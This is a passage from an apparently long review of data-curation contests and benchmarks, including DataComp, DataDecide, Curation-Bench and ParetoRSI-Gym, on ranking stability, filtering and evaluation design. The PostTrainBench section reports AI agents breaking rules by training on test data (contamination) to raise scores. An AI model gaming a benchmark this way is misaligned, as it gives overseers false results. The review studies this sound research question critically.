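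Yu and colleagues also applied methods developed on the pool of 128 million pairs to the pool of 1.28 billion and got inconsistent results. They saw similar inconsistencies when they compared other entrants' methods across DataComp's leaderboards. They give no figures for this, so it is unclear how much of the inconsistency was noise and how much was a real change in which filter was best.

### What a correlation of 0.71 permits

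Gadre and colleagues measured how well the ranking of their baseline filters held from one scale to another. For the leaderboard score, the rank correlation was 0.85 between the two smallest scales, 0.88 between the middle two, and 0.71 between the smallest and the 1.28 billion scale. For ImageNet accuracy, the three correlations were between 0.81 and 0.90. Gadre and colleagues conclude that rankings are largely consistent across scales and that small scales are a useful guide.

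A rank correlation is 1 if two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. One common version is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of filters and d is how many places a filter moves. The seven main baselines moved as follows:

| Filter | Rank at 12.8 million | Rank at 128 million | Rank at 1.28 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score, top 30% | 1 | 1 (tied) | 2 |
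| Images close to ImageNet | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| ImageNet names in caption | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Close to ImageNet and top 30% | 4 | 1 (tied) | 1 |
| Basic rules | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| LAION-2B rule | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| None | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Between the first and last columns, the squared changes in rank add up to 28, so Spearman's ρ is 0.5. Of the 21 possible pairs of filters, 15 are in the same order at both scales. The filter later used to create DataComp-1B came fourth at the smallest scale, so an entrant who could train only at that scale would have discarded it.

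The correlation for the full set of baselines is higher, perhaps because that set includes some very bad filters. A random 1% of the smallest pool, for example, scored 0.078, while the best filter scored 0.173. A difference this large shows up at any scale, which raises the correlation but doesn't help anyone choose between the best filters.

Even a very high correlation between scales leaves room for a wrong choice at the top. If ten filters keep their order except that the first and second swap places, ρ is still 0.99, and ρ doesn't measure how much worse the second one is. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, studies the general problem of using a test that takes few resources to pick the best candidate on each of several tasks. With 15 or more candidates, an ordinary correlation of 0.9 between test scores and true performance puts no limit on how far the chosen candidate can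 fall short of the best. This is a worst case, and most tests with that correlation would do far better.

### How often small runs pick the right dataset

Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used 1,050 training runs to test whether rankings of text datasets hold across model sizes. They compared 25 datasets, including C4 and the DataComp-LM baseline, as well as variants with other filters. For each dataset, they trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, with three random seeds per size. They then checked, for every pair of datasets, whether results from a small model correctly predicted which dataset would give higher average accuracy on ten multiple-choice tests at 1 billion parameters.

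Rankings from models with 150 million parameters were correct for about 80% of pairs of datasets, compared with 50% for guessing. That is a good result, since such a model needs only about 2% of the large model's compute. The mistakes are probably concentrated among nearly equal datasets, where they do little harm, but the percentage doesn't guarantee that. A ranking that put the worst of the 25 datasets first and the others in the correct order would be wrong on only 24 of the 300 pairs, for an accuracy of 92%.

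Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting a curve to the results of several small models and extending it to the large size. None of the eight beat ranking the datasets with one small model using the same amount of compute, though in principle curve fitting should work better because it can predict when one dataset will overtake another.

The choice of benchmark made more difference. ARC-Easy, the school science test, gave reliable choices with very little computing, while HellaSwag needed much more and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, was nearly useless. A benchmark is more useful if repeated runs on the same data give similar scores (low noise) and different datasets give different scores (wide spread). *Signal and Noise* (2025) calculates the ratio of spread to noise and finds that benchmarks with a higher ratio tend to give small-scale rankings that hold at larger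 scale. DataComp's near-random tasks have noise and hardly any spread, so they are poorly suited to ranking datasets.

Another improvement is to measure the probability a model assigns to the correct answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 10% and a wrong one 30%. If better data raise the correct answer's probability to 20%, the model still gets the question wrong, so its accuracy doesn't change, but the probability has doubled. Comparing small models by this measure identified the better dataset in over 80% of pairs on MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two coding tests, using 0.01% of the large model's compute. The measure did not help on two maths tests.

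DataDecide's largest models, at 1 billion parameters, are small by current standards, and the project tested only one ratio of training text to model size. Results were still noisy at 1 billion parameters, where the standard deviation across the three seeds was as high as two percentage points on most tests for some datasets.

### The learning rate can reverse a ranking

DataDecide and the contests use the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. A company that adopts a dataset, however, will tune the settings to suit it. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that the goal of a small run should be to predict which dataset is best after such tuning.

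The learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model, mattered most. The team trained 125-million-parameter models on DataComp-LM's baseline dataset and on a version with more of the repetitive text removed. The baseline produced the better model at one common learning rate, but at a slightly higher rate the version with less repetition did better, both in predicting text and on five benchmarks.

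The explanation starts with what one training step does to the model's error on the test text. For a learning rate η, the improvement is roughly

improvement ≈ aη − bη²

Here a measures how much the training data move the model in a direction that helps on the test text, and b measures how much overshooting hurts. Suppose dataset A has a = 3 and b = 20, and dataset B has a = 2 and b = 5. At η = 0.01, A improves the model by 0.028 and B by 0.0195. At η = 0.1, A improves it by 0.10 and B by 0.15, so the order reverses.

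At a tiny learning rate, only a matters. The team therefore proposes training the small models at a rate 10 to 100 times lower than usual. The resulting models perform poorly but still rank datasets well. Across 23 datasets, the rank correlation between small models trained at standard rates and a larger model tuned separately for each dataset was below 0.75. With the low rates, it rose above 0.92. The larger models had at most 1 billion parameters, and no run repeated any data.

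This makes the ranking more stable but doesn't broaden what it measures. Wang and colleagues point out that a ranking measures how similar the training data are to the test data. A contest that adopted their method would more reliably identify the data closest to its tests, which is good only if the tests cover everything that matters.

When Wang and colleagues changed settings other than the learning rate, rankings stayed fairly stable, which fits the DataComp organisers' results with a different batch size.

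### Why strict filters suit small budgets

A strict filter leaves less data, so a long training run has to repeat it. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied what happens when training gets longer but the pool stays the same. They used DataComp's pool of 128 million pairs and trained CLIP models on between 32 million and 640 million examples, counting repeats.

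LAION's filter keeps about a tenth of the pool. At the contest's budget of 128 million examples, training on this subset beat training on the unfiltered pool by an average of 7.5 percentage points across 18 tasks. The lead shrank with longer training, and beyond about 450 million examples, when the model had seen each filtered pair about 35 times, the unfiltered pool gave better results.

To predict such reversals, the team divided the pool into groups by quality score and gave each group a utility b, which describes how quickly training on it reduces the model's error. (The paper writes b as a negative number. The sign is dropped here.) The utility fades with repetition:

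b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

where τ is the number of repeats that halves it. The best tenth of the pool started at 0.18 and the fourth-best tenth at 0.10. If τ were 4, four repeats would reduce the best tenth to 0.09, and fresh examples from the fourth tenth would become more useful. In the experiments, the best tenth did fall behind after its fourth pass.

The best threshold therefore depends on the training budget. In the team's curves, ImageNet accuracy is highest when keeping the top 10% of the pool for budgets up to 100 million examples, the top 20% from there to 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. The contest's winning filter could easily be the wrong choice for a training run five times as long.

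DataComp's four scales can't show this, because the pool grows in step with the training budget. A filter that keeps a tenth of the pool leads to ten passes over the data at every scale. The two strictest filters in the table of ranks above climbed as the scale increased. Goyal and colleagues suggest this may be because CLIP training compares examples with one another, so ten times as many examples allow a hundred times as many comparisons and repeated data stay useful for longer. Loose filters benefit when the budget is large relative to the pool, and a large budget alone may not be enough.

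### Repeating filtered text

Repetition may be less of a problem for text if developers adjust the training. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared DataComp-LM's baseline dataset with the reproduction of RefinedWeb from which it was selected, which is more loosely filtered and about ten times larger. Across a wide range of budgets, ten passes over the baseline gave a higher CORE score than one pass over the larger dataset.

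The effect of repeating the strictly filtered data depended on weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorising. A model with 12.6 billion parameters had a CORE score of 0.550 after a single pass over the data, but 0.489 after ten passes over a tenth as much data at the usual weight decay. Doubling the weight decay raised the ten-pass score to 0.523, recovering more than half of the loss from repetition.

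Fang and colleagues conclude that filtering stays important as budgets grow, but they expect RefinedWeb to do better if data become much scarcer than computing. They also warn that filtering may remove knowledge or abilities that their evaluations don't measure. DataComp-LM used the CORE score to develop the strict filter, so the comparison favours that filter.

*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* reports no clear trend in the best filtering threshold as compute increased, after accounting for noise. Its experiments always had enough filtered text to avoid repetition. This fits the idea that strict filters lose their advantage more because of repetition than because of model size.

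### Training on unfiltered web text

In May 2026, Mohri and colleagues asked which dataset would produce the best model if compute were unlimited. For each dataset, they varied model size and training length and looked for the lowest error they could reach.

They could not train on all of Common Crawl, so they drew a random sample of 670 million tokens from DataComp-LM's pool and applied five filters to it:

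| Filter | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "with" | 50.4% |
| Little repetition within the document | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% |
| DataComp-LM's baseline (also removes duplicates and uses the quality classifier) | 2.1% |

They trained models on each version and measured how well the models predicted text from three other datasets: the English part of C4, FineWeb-Edu and a set of artificial textbooks and stories. All three contain fairly clean text, which should favour the filters.

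At 15 million parameters, models trained on the unfiltered sample did worse than those trained with the four looser filters, however long training lasted. From 330 million parameters upwards, models trained on the unfiltered sample did better than those trained with any of the five filters after enough training, and larger models reached this point sooner. The best result overall came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample. Results on three easy benchmarks were much noisier but showed roughly the same pattern.

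DataComp-LM's filter keeps 2.1% of the 670 million tokens, or about 14 million, which is far too little for a large model and could make the comparison unfair. Mohri and colleagues therefore tested the filter with 100 million tokens, more than RefinedWeb had, and it still did worse than the unfiltered sample.

They also deliberately added documents with the words in random order. This made small models worse, but a model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the scrambled documents than without them, even when there were twice as many scrambled documents as real ones. Scrambled text still shows which words occur together. The team suspects that a large model has room to keep good and bad data apart internally and a small one doesn't. They expect false statements in otherwise normal text to do real harm, but in a brief search of Common Crawl for material related to MMLU questions,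 they found far more documents that supported the correct answers than contradicted them.

*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) warns that, for small models, prediction error on generic text correlates poorly with task performance. This may be part of why Mohri and colleagues reach a different conclusion from Fang and colleagues, who used CORE. The two teams also asked different questions. Fang and colleagues trained for the same amount on both datasets and made only one pass through the loosely filtered one, while Mohri and colleagues trained on each dataset until further training brought little improvement.

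### The extrapolation to 10³⁰ operations

A sample of 670 million tokens is tiny, so Mohri and colleagues repeated the comparison with samples of up to 10 billion tokens and models of up to 7 billion parameters. To save compute, they compared unfiltered data only with RefinedWeb. Unfiltered data needed more passes to overtake RefinedWeb when the samples were larger. With a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass at 670 million tokens, three at 2 billion and ten at 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes, and with 80 million parameters, unfiltered data never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest sample.

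They used these crossing points to estimate how much compute a model trained on DataComp-LM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens would need to beat one trained on RefinedWeb. One estimate assumed 600 training tokens per parameter, and the other assumed four passes over the pool. Both gave about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest training runs at about 5 × 10²⁶, some 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

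The two estimates agree less than they seem to. Training takes roughly

operations = 6 × parameters × tokens

so the first estimate implies a model with about 17 trillion parameters that goes through the pool about 40 times, and the second a model with about 170 trillion parameters. The full pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample, and the team had to extrapolate some of the crossing points themselves. A small error in the slope of the line could therefore change the answer by a factor of ten or more. The trend could also break, because models sometimes got worse after 100 or more passes. Nor does the estimate apply to DataComp-LM's own, stricter filter, which the team didn't include in the larger experiments.

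Contests use far less compute than this. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens, one of DataComp-LM's standard settings, takes about 6 × 10²¹ operations, less than a hundred-millionth of the estimate.

### Small budgets and the loss of diversity

These experiments suggest that part of the conflict between score and diversity comes from the size of the training budget. In a short run with plenty of good data, each Swahili caption or obscure web page displaces something more useful for the tests. When the run is long and the pool is limited, it instead replaces a repeat of data the model has already seen many times, so even an entrant who cared only about the score would have a reason to keep it.

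In experiments by Mohri and colleagues, an English-language filter removed 72% of the tokens, presumably mostly text in other languages. Large models did better when trained with the removed text than without it, even though the team measured success only on English.

Neither DataComp nor DataComp-LM rewards this. Both provide more raw data for larger budgets, so even a very strict filter leaves enough to train on. This is realistic for developers of small models, who have more web text than they can use. They still face the conflict, and a contest at their scale correctly shows which filters score best.

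Looser filters also wouldn't restore diversity evenly. Lowering a CLIP score threshold from the top 10% to the top 30% admits the next-best pairs by the same score, which still favours English captions. Only removing the filter altogether would eliminate its skew, but that would also bring back the abusive text and private documents. Mohri and colleagues did not test for toxic output, dialects or knowledge of particular regions, so it is unknown whether the groups that filters exclude would benefit from looser ones.

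## Contests in which AI agents curate the data

Most of the entrants described so far were people, who can devise and program only a limited number of filters. Since early 2026, several benchmarks have given this job to AI agents, language models that run commands on a computer and work through long tasks on their own. An agent can start on a new filter as soon as the previous one is scored. If optimising a score harms qualities the score doesn't measure, as Goodhart's law suggests, agents could do more harm than people just by trying more filters.

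### The loop in Curation-Bench

Kang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?*, introduced Curation-Bench. As in DataComp, the model, training and tests are fixed, but the agent gets many attempts and sees the result of each:

1. The agent inspects the pool and the records of its earlier attempts.
2. It writes a program that selects the training data.
3. The benchmark's software checks the selection's size and format, and compares it with the test questions to catch copies.
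4. The software trains the model on the selection and tests it.
5. The agent sees the average score and the score on each test, then revises its program.

A session usually has ten attempts, and its result is the best score among them.

In the main task, the agent picks 10,000 examples for training LLaVA-1.5-7B, a vision-language model, from a pool of 665,000 questions and answers, most of them about images. The score is the trained model's average over eight benchmarks, which cover skills such as maths and reading text in pictures. Kang and colleagues tested four agents in three sessions each and compared them with published selection methods.

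| How the data were selected | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 28.8 |
| Random, average of ten runs | 31.9 |
| Random, best of ten runs | 32.5 |
| D4 (removes near-duplicates and ignores the tests) | 32.0 |
| DSIR (matches the wording of the tests) | 32.5 |
| ARDS and ICONS (designed for this kind of data) | 33.2 and 33.3 |
| LESS (estimates each example's effect on the tests) | 33.6 |
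| Kimi K2.5 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 33.3 |
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | 33.7 |
| All 665,000 examples | 37.1 |

The agents roughly matched the human-designed methods without any special instruction in data curation. They were also reliable, with fewer than ten of over 500 attempts crashing for reasons other than outside problems.

However, the comparison favours the agents, because their figures are the best of ten attempts and the published methods' figures are averages. Scores for random selection had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the best of ten equally good attempts would be about 0.5 points above their mean. Subtracting 0.5 from Claude Code's result gives 33.2, which is no better than ARDS. That correction is probably too large, since an agent's ten attempts aren't equally good. But luck clearly matters, because when the agent in one session repeated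 its best policy with a different random draw, the score fell from 33.1 to 32.3.

The advantage was much clearer on DataComp itself. Claude Code filtered the smallest pool, about a third of which could no longer be downloaded, and reached a leaderboard score of 0.166, compared with 0.147 for keeping the top 30% by CLIP score. The standard deviations were 0.003 to 0.004, too small for luck to explain the lead. But with two other vision-language models and one other instruction dataset, agents beat random selection by only 0.4 points.

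### What the agents tried

With minimal instructions, the agents mostly adjusted how much data came from each source. In one typical session, Claude Code dropped the text-only conversations, took similar amounts from five image sources, and then spent most of its attempts changing the proportions. Only 27% of its attempts across sessions introduced a new kind of policy. Agents often wrote that they wanted "higher quality" or more diversity without saying how they would measure it, and some spent attempts on new random seeds. (Opus 4.7 labelled the attempts, so it was partly judging its own work.)

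Kang and colleagues then changed the agent's instructions. Giving it a list of possible strategies or summaries of research papers made little difference to the best scores. Requiring it to justify every attempt with evidence lowered the average result to 32.9. Requiring it to adapt a published method each time raised the average to 34.0, and one session reached 34.9.

The winning policy in that session selected data using the untrained model's errors. The agent measured how badly the model predicted each of 50,000 examples, removed those with the very highest error on the answers, which were probably garbled, and selected the worst-predicted examples from the rest. The result beat ICONS and ARDS even when those methods used ten times as much data (34.5 and 34.1). Scores were higher than with random data on seven of the eight benchmarks, and a third of the total gain came from MMBench. Another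 session with the same instructions reached only 32.6.

### How the search dropped variety

The logs also show what happened when agents tried to make the data more varied. The first four rows below come from the session that reached 34.9, and the last from a session in which the agent had to justify its attempts.

| Policy | Score | Best score before it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove near-copies and spread choices over groups of similar text | 31.88 | 32.19 |
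| Take equal numbers from each group of similar questions | 31.49 | 32.19 |
| Take hard examples, spread over 20 groups | 33.70 | 33.71 |
| Take hard examples without the noisiest, spread over 20 groups | 33.72 | 34.86 |
| Require several types of question about each image | 31.75 | 33.12 |

The agent discarded all five. In the third case, the more varied selection scored only 0.01 points below the best, far less than the noise. Someone who valued variety could have kept it without measurably lowering the score, but the loop keeps only changes that raise it.

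In another session, taking equal amounts from five image sources raised the score, so these results don't show that variety always lowers scores. The agent also attributed the second policy's failure to a shortage of academic content, so that policy may have been a poor way of adding variety. The policies varied topics and question types, and none were based on which people or places the images showed.

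A further experiment let the agent rewrite examples as well as select them. The agent read the questions that the trained model got wrong, classified each mistake, and rewrote training examples to correct it. With the best of three rewriting models, the score reached 34.1 after ten attempts and 34.7 after twenty. This approach tailors data to the tests even more directly than the ByteDance team's did. The rewritten examples may teach useful skills, but Curation-Bench can't show whether those skills help on other tasks, because the eight benchmarks that guide the agent also determine its final score.

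### Five domains and hidden tests in ParetoRSI-Gym

*PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem by keeping the final tests hidden. Its agents must improve a language model in maths, science, medicine, finance and code at the same time. The name refers to a Pareto improvement, which makes at least one thing better and nothing worse.

In each of five rounds, the agent searches the dataset website Hugging Face, selects up to 40,000 examples and chooses some training settings. It then sees the model's score in each domain and its wrong answers. The hidden tests come only after the last round. For code, they are a different benchmark. In the other four domains, they are different questions from the same benchmark, so they can detect a model that has memorised particular questions but not one that has only learned the style of the test. The agents also know that the visible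 scores won't decide their result, so they have less reason to chase those scores than they would on a leaderboard.

Wang and colleagues ran three agents on three models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They took the round with the best visible scores and measured how much its scores changed on the hidden tests. The average change was +2.3 points for Claude Code with Opus 5, +0.6 for Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, and -0.3 for CheetahClaw with a DeepSeek model.

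They don't report an overall gap between visible and hidden gains, but they compare the two in detail for one run, in which both moved in the same direction. For code, the visible score stayed within 3 points of its starting value while the hidden score rose by up to 11, the opposite of what overfitting would produce. That is encouraging, but the evidence comes from one run and the two code benchmarks differ.

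The agents often improved a model and then made it worse. In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best visible scores came before the last round. Across those seven, the final model did worse on the hidden test than the earlier, best-scoring model in 24 of 35 results for individual domains. In one run, the third round improved all five domains, but the final model had lost the gains in maths and science.

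The team also tried a version in which the agent found the data and a person decided which examples to use. These are the hidden-test scores for two of the models:

| Model and curator | Maths | Science | Medicine | Finance | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B before curation | 65.3 | 31.9 | 39.4 | 24.5 | 65.0 | 45.2 |
| Claude Code | 61.0 | 33.3 | 43.7 | 24.5 | 71.9 | 46.9 |
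| Agent and person | 72.5 | 25.9 | 40.4 | 28.0 | 66.0 | 46.5 |
| Ministral-3-3B before curation | 38.9 | 27.7 | 23.7 | 17.6 | 26.7 | 26.9 |
| Claude Code | 34.6 | 29.0 | 38.5 | 19.6 | 39.3 | 32.2 |
| Agent and person | 65.7 | 19.7 | 39.7 | 20.0 | 50.5 | 39.1 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that human involvement remains important, and the person had a large advantage on Ministral. But Claude Code's curation lowered maths scores on both models, and the person's curation lowered science scores by even more. An average across subjects would have hidden both losses. Claude Code's large gain in medicine on Ministral came partly from teaching the model to end its answers with a letter, as the test required.

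One run shows how scoring a skill can protect it. Claude Code first chose short maths solutions because more of them fit into the data budget. The third model, Olmo, had relied on long reasoning, and its maths score fell by 20 points. The agent saw the drop and switched to longer solutions, which raised the score above its starting value in the next round. If maths had not been scored, the agent would have had no sign of the drop.

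### Benchmarks with a single target

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gives an AI agent ten hours on one chip to raise a small model's score on one chosen benchmark by any training method. The rules forbid training on the test data, but there is no test of other skills. The best agent averaged 23.2%, against 51.1% for the official versions of the same models. On a test of calling software functions, however, an agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, while Google's own version scored 67%. Rank and colleagues point out that the agent's model was narrower than Google's, which was trained for general use.

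Some agents also broke the rules. An automatic audit flagged 23 cases of contamination across five agents, including 12 in the top-scoring agent's 84 runs. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. But the second-best agent had no violations, and the audit may have made mistakes. Flagged runs received only the untrained model's score, so agents gained nothing from cheating that was detected.

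Researchers have since begun trying to improve results on PostTrainBench itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that do so, including one that organises the search for better data. *TrainExplorer* (2026) tests newer agents on the same seven benchmarks.

*RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026) fixes the training method and lets agents construct data for one benchmark at a time. The official score comes from a fresh run on the same questions the agent used to choose its best model, so it can reveal a lucky search score but doesn't test broader ability. The search and official scores differed by 3.9 points on average. In the worst case, a model that had scored 64% during the search got 52% officially, below the 61% it had scored before any training.

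In DataPrep-Bench, by contrast, the methods turn books into training data without repeated feedback from the tests. Liang and colleagues found that adding this data often lowered scores. They also compared ways to predict a dataset's value before training. Similarity to a sample of data from the target domain was the most reliable predictor, and measures of diversity did worse. But they define value as the effect on benchmark scores, so diversity may still be useful for other purposes.

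### Does more search widen the gap?

In Curation-Bench, average results kept rising as Kang and colleagues extended sessions from ten attempts to fifty. They see this as a useful way to use computing power when good data are scarce. Part of the rise must be luck, because with the noise they measured for random selection, the best of fifty equally good attempts would score about 0.2 points higher than the best of ten. The rest could come from better data in general or from a closer fit to the eight benchmarks, and there is no way to tell without hidden tests.

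ParetoRSI-Gym has hidden tests, but its five rounds are too few to show the effects of a long search. Later rounds often made performance worse, but the visible scores usually fell too, so this looks more like poor judgement by the agents than a gain in the visible score at the expense of other performance. These benchmarks therefore neither show nor rule out that the gap between scored and unscored performance grows with more search.

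These contests also provide almost no information about diversity of people, minority coverage or safety. The partial exception is Curation-Bench's DataComp task. Its average score includes two diversity tests, Dollar Street and GeoDE, but Kang and colleagues report only the average. ParetoRSI-Gym covers only English. Rank and colleagues leave for future work whether agents follow safety constraints during training.

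In 49 of the 50 rounds that Wang and colleagues logged, the agent chose thousands of training examples without first opening a single one in full. Such an agent would probably miss abusive text or private documents unless a dataset's description or a short preview revealed them. Each agent also tended to reuse the same datasets across runs. Two runs of the same agent shared 24% of all the datasets that either had used, compared with 7% for runs of different agents, and the overlap was no higher when the two runs were training the same model. If many entrants relied on the same agent, their datasets would probably become more alike.

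Kang and colleagues warn that agents may silently remove underrepresented groups from training data, though they haven't tested whether this happens. They recommend that people or programs review each selection before use. Curation-Bench saves the list of examples selected in every attempt, so researchers could compare pass rates between early and late attempts without training another model.

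## Evaluation designs that protect what the score omits

Contest organisers can protect what a benchmark average leaves out by hiding some tests, scoring models on the groups for which they work worst, setting minimum standards, or publishing what each filter removed. A design that prevents overfitting may still do nothing to protect coverage or safety.

### Secret tests

If only the organisers can see the test set, entrants can't copy its answers into their data or tune a filter to its quirks. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of Thai legal questions, has a design that a data contest could adopt. It splits 1,670 questions into a hidden set for the ranking, a published set for developers, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the hidden set if it leaks. All 13 models tested scored within 0.07 points of their full-benchmark score on the hidden set. A model that does much better on the published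 questions than on the hidden ones has probably trained on the published ones.

Hidden answers become less secret as people keep submitting, because every reported score reveals a little about them. According to *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026), the organisers of the ARC reasoning test had reported about 10,000 scores on the same 100 hidden tasks by 2024. Organisers can slow this loss of secrecy by reporting fewer scores, as the Ladder does, or by replacing the questions.

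Gadre and colleagues planned to release DataComp's three secret test sets after a year. It is unclear what became of the sets, and DataComp's public instructions for entrants don't mention them. The instructions have entrants train and test their models on their own computers, and uploading the trained model is optional. The organisers can't run a secret test on a model they don't have, so a contest that relies on such tests would need to make uploading compulsory.

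Secret tests also require trust. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) points out that outsiders can't reproduce the results and that everyone who handles the questions has to keep them secret. The FACTS Grounding leaderboard compromises by publishing half of its test set. DataComp has a further conflict of interest, because its organisers build their own baselines and know what the secret tests contain.

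Truong, Wang and colleagues propose a different compromise in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* They would keep the questions secret but publish what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that it does so. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, already works like this.

### Held-out families of tasks

A secret test of the same kind as the public ones can't reveal a property that those tests miss, because it changes only the items and keeps the same tasks. For example, the models that Pouget and colleagues trained on English-only data beat those trained on worldwide data by about two points on ImageNet. A secret set of new ImageNet-style photos would presumably show a similar lead. The result would be accurate, but the organisers wouldn't learn from it that the English-only models confuse a tower in Tehran with one in Toronto.

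To detect damage to abilities that the targeted benchmarks don't measure, the hidden tests must cover different tasks, regions or languages. When Apple's researchers chose data to match ten standard tests, the damage appeared only on 39 other tests. In the DCVLR contest, the winning data did not help overall on the benchmarks that the organisers withheld until the end. New questions from the targeted benchmarks would have shown only the gains.

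A hidden family of tests stops being hidden once the organisers publish detailed results, so they would need to replace it regularly, perhaps by adding it to the public score each year and bringing in a new one. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) describes AntiLeakBench, which automatically builds questions from information newer than a model's training data. A contest with a frozen pool could more easily use new questions about old facts. *DataComp-LM*'s pool contains only pages from before 2023, so it can't contain a question written in 2026, but a model trained on it could answer the question only if it concerned older facts. Entrants who mix in newer sources could still introduce leaks.

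Entrants can't easily tune their data to tests they don't know about, although they can guess. A bigger problem is that the organisers may choose the wrong tests. For example, the English-only and worldwide models did not differ significantly at matching Crossmodal-3600 images with English captions, even though the images come from 36 language regions and so seem like a good check on coverage.

### Scoring the worst group

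A contest can also use worst-group accuracy instead of average accuracy, as DataComp already does on three of its 38 tasks. This keeps gains for a large group from hiding losses for a small one. One of the three, the satellite-image task FMoW, comes from WILDS, a collection of tests for how well models cope with unfamiliar conditions. WILDS scores satellite images by worst-region accuracy, tumour images by plain accuracy, and wildlife photos by an average over 182 animal classes, so that a rare animal counts as much as a common one.

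Worst-group scoring doesn't always change which training set ranks first. In the translation experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, five training sets ranked in the same order by accuracy in GeoDE's worst region as by leaderboard score. Worst-group scoring is more likely to matter on Dollar Street, where DataComp's better models had a larger gap between the average and the worst-off income group.

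The main drawback of scoring filters by their worst-performing group is noise. DataComp's version of Dollar Street has 3,503 test images. If these were divided equally among four income groups and accuracy were around 50%, the standard error for each group would be about 1.7 percentage points, twice that for the whole set. The lowest of several noisy scores also tends to be lower than the true minimum.

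Entrants can game a worst-group score by improving the worst group only until another group becomes the worst. They can also raise a group's score by improving results for its easiest members. For example, an entrant could raise the score for Africa with photos from well-off urban homes.

Group labels are a smaller problem in test sets than in audits of training data. Dollar Street's collectors recorded each household's income, and GeoDE's collectors checked their photos by hand. Race and gender remain difficult to label, even in a test set.

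### One set of results, two winners

The means published by Pouget and colleagues show how much a ranking depends on which tests are chosen and how they are weighted. The table compares their English-only models with those trained on translated worldwide data. All averages are calculated from their results.

| Tests in the score | English only | Worldwide, translated | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet alone | 70.36 | 68.23 | English only |
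| ImageNet, Dollar Street, landmarks, GeoDE and MaRVL, equally weighted | 64.57 | 66.09 | Worldwide |
| The same without landmarks | 69.75 | 70.25 | Worldwide |
| All five, plus COCO as one test | 62.32 | 62.72 | Worldwide |
| All five, plus COCO as two tests | 60.72 | 60.32 | English only |
| ImageNet seven times, Dollar Street and GeoDE once each | 70.32 | 68.93 | English only |

A minor scoring decision determines which dataset ranks first. The worldwide data win if the organisers average COCO's two matching scores and count them as one test, but the English-only data win if they count the scores separately.

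Suppose ImageNet has weight w and the other four tests share the rest equally. The worldwide models are 2.13 points worse on ImageNet and on average 2.435 points better on the other four, so their lead is

lead = 2.435 × (1 − w) − 2.13 × w

This is zero when w is about 0.53, and the English-only data score higher when w is above that. The last row of the table roughly imitates DataComp, where seven of the 38 tasks involve ImageNet-style recognition. It assumes that scores on the six tasks other than ImageNet itself would change in line with the ImageNet score, which may not be true.

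Translation matters too. Worldwide data with the original captions average 64.58 on the five tests, a tie with English-only data.

### Who should set the weights?

An equal average is also a choice of weights. Nobody can derive the right weights from the data, because they depend on what people will use the model for and whose needs count.

*Dynaboard* (2021) describes a platform that lets users choose how much each measurement counts, so someone who cares more about fairness can give it a higher weight and change the ranking. The combined score, the Dynascore, converts different measurements into common units of performance. The conversion rates depend on which models are on the leaderboard, so adding a model can change how the others compare. Suppose model A scores two points higher than model B on accuracy but five points lower on fairness. If each point of fairness is worth 0.3 points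 of accuracy, A leads by 0.5. If a new model changes the rate to 0.5, B leads by 0.5.

The Dynaboard paper warns against quoting a Dynascore without reporting at least the dataset, the weights and the time. Letting users set the weights makes it harder to optimise for a single number, but developers can advertise whichever weights make them win. Many users will probably keep the default weights, which the organisers still have to choose.

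Truong and colleagues discuss an economic model in which the organisers choose the skill weights at random. Suppose an entrant who spends a share x of their effort on skill A and the rest on skill B scores 2x on A and 1 − x on B. With equal weights, the average is (1 + x) / 2, so the entrant does best by putting all their effort into A. If the organisers instead announce that a coin toss will decide which skill counts, a very cautious entrant chooses x = 1/3 and scores 0.67 either way. This depends on entrants disliking risk, and in a contest where only first place matters, some would gamble on A. Random weights also can't protect a skill that is never scored.

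A more practical approach would be to publish rankings under several sets of weights, fixed before anyone submits. The people choosing the weights should include some who will use the models and some from groups the data might neglect. They will disagree, but others will be able to see what the ranking depends on.

### Separate scores and the Pareto front

Organisers can also avoid weighting the scores by publishing each one separately and marking the entries on the Pareto front. An entry is on the front if no other entry is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. ParetoRSI-Gym gives its AI agents this kind of feedback.

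Pouget and colleagues tried 15 ways of combining English-only and translated worldwide data, in addition to using each alone. These are five of the 17 results:

| Training data | ImageNet | World landmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Worldwide for a sixth of training, then English | 70.87% | 44.81% |
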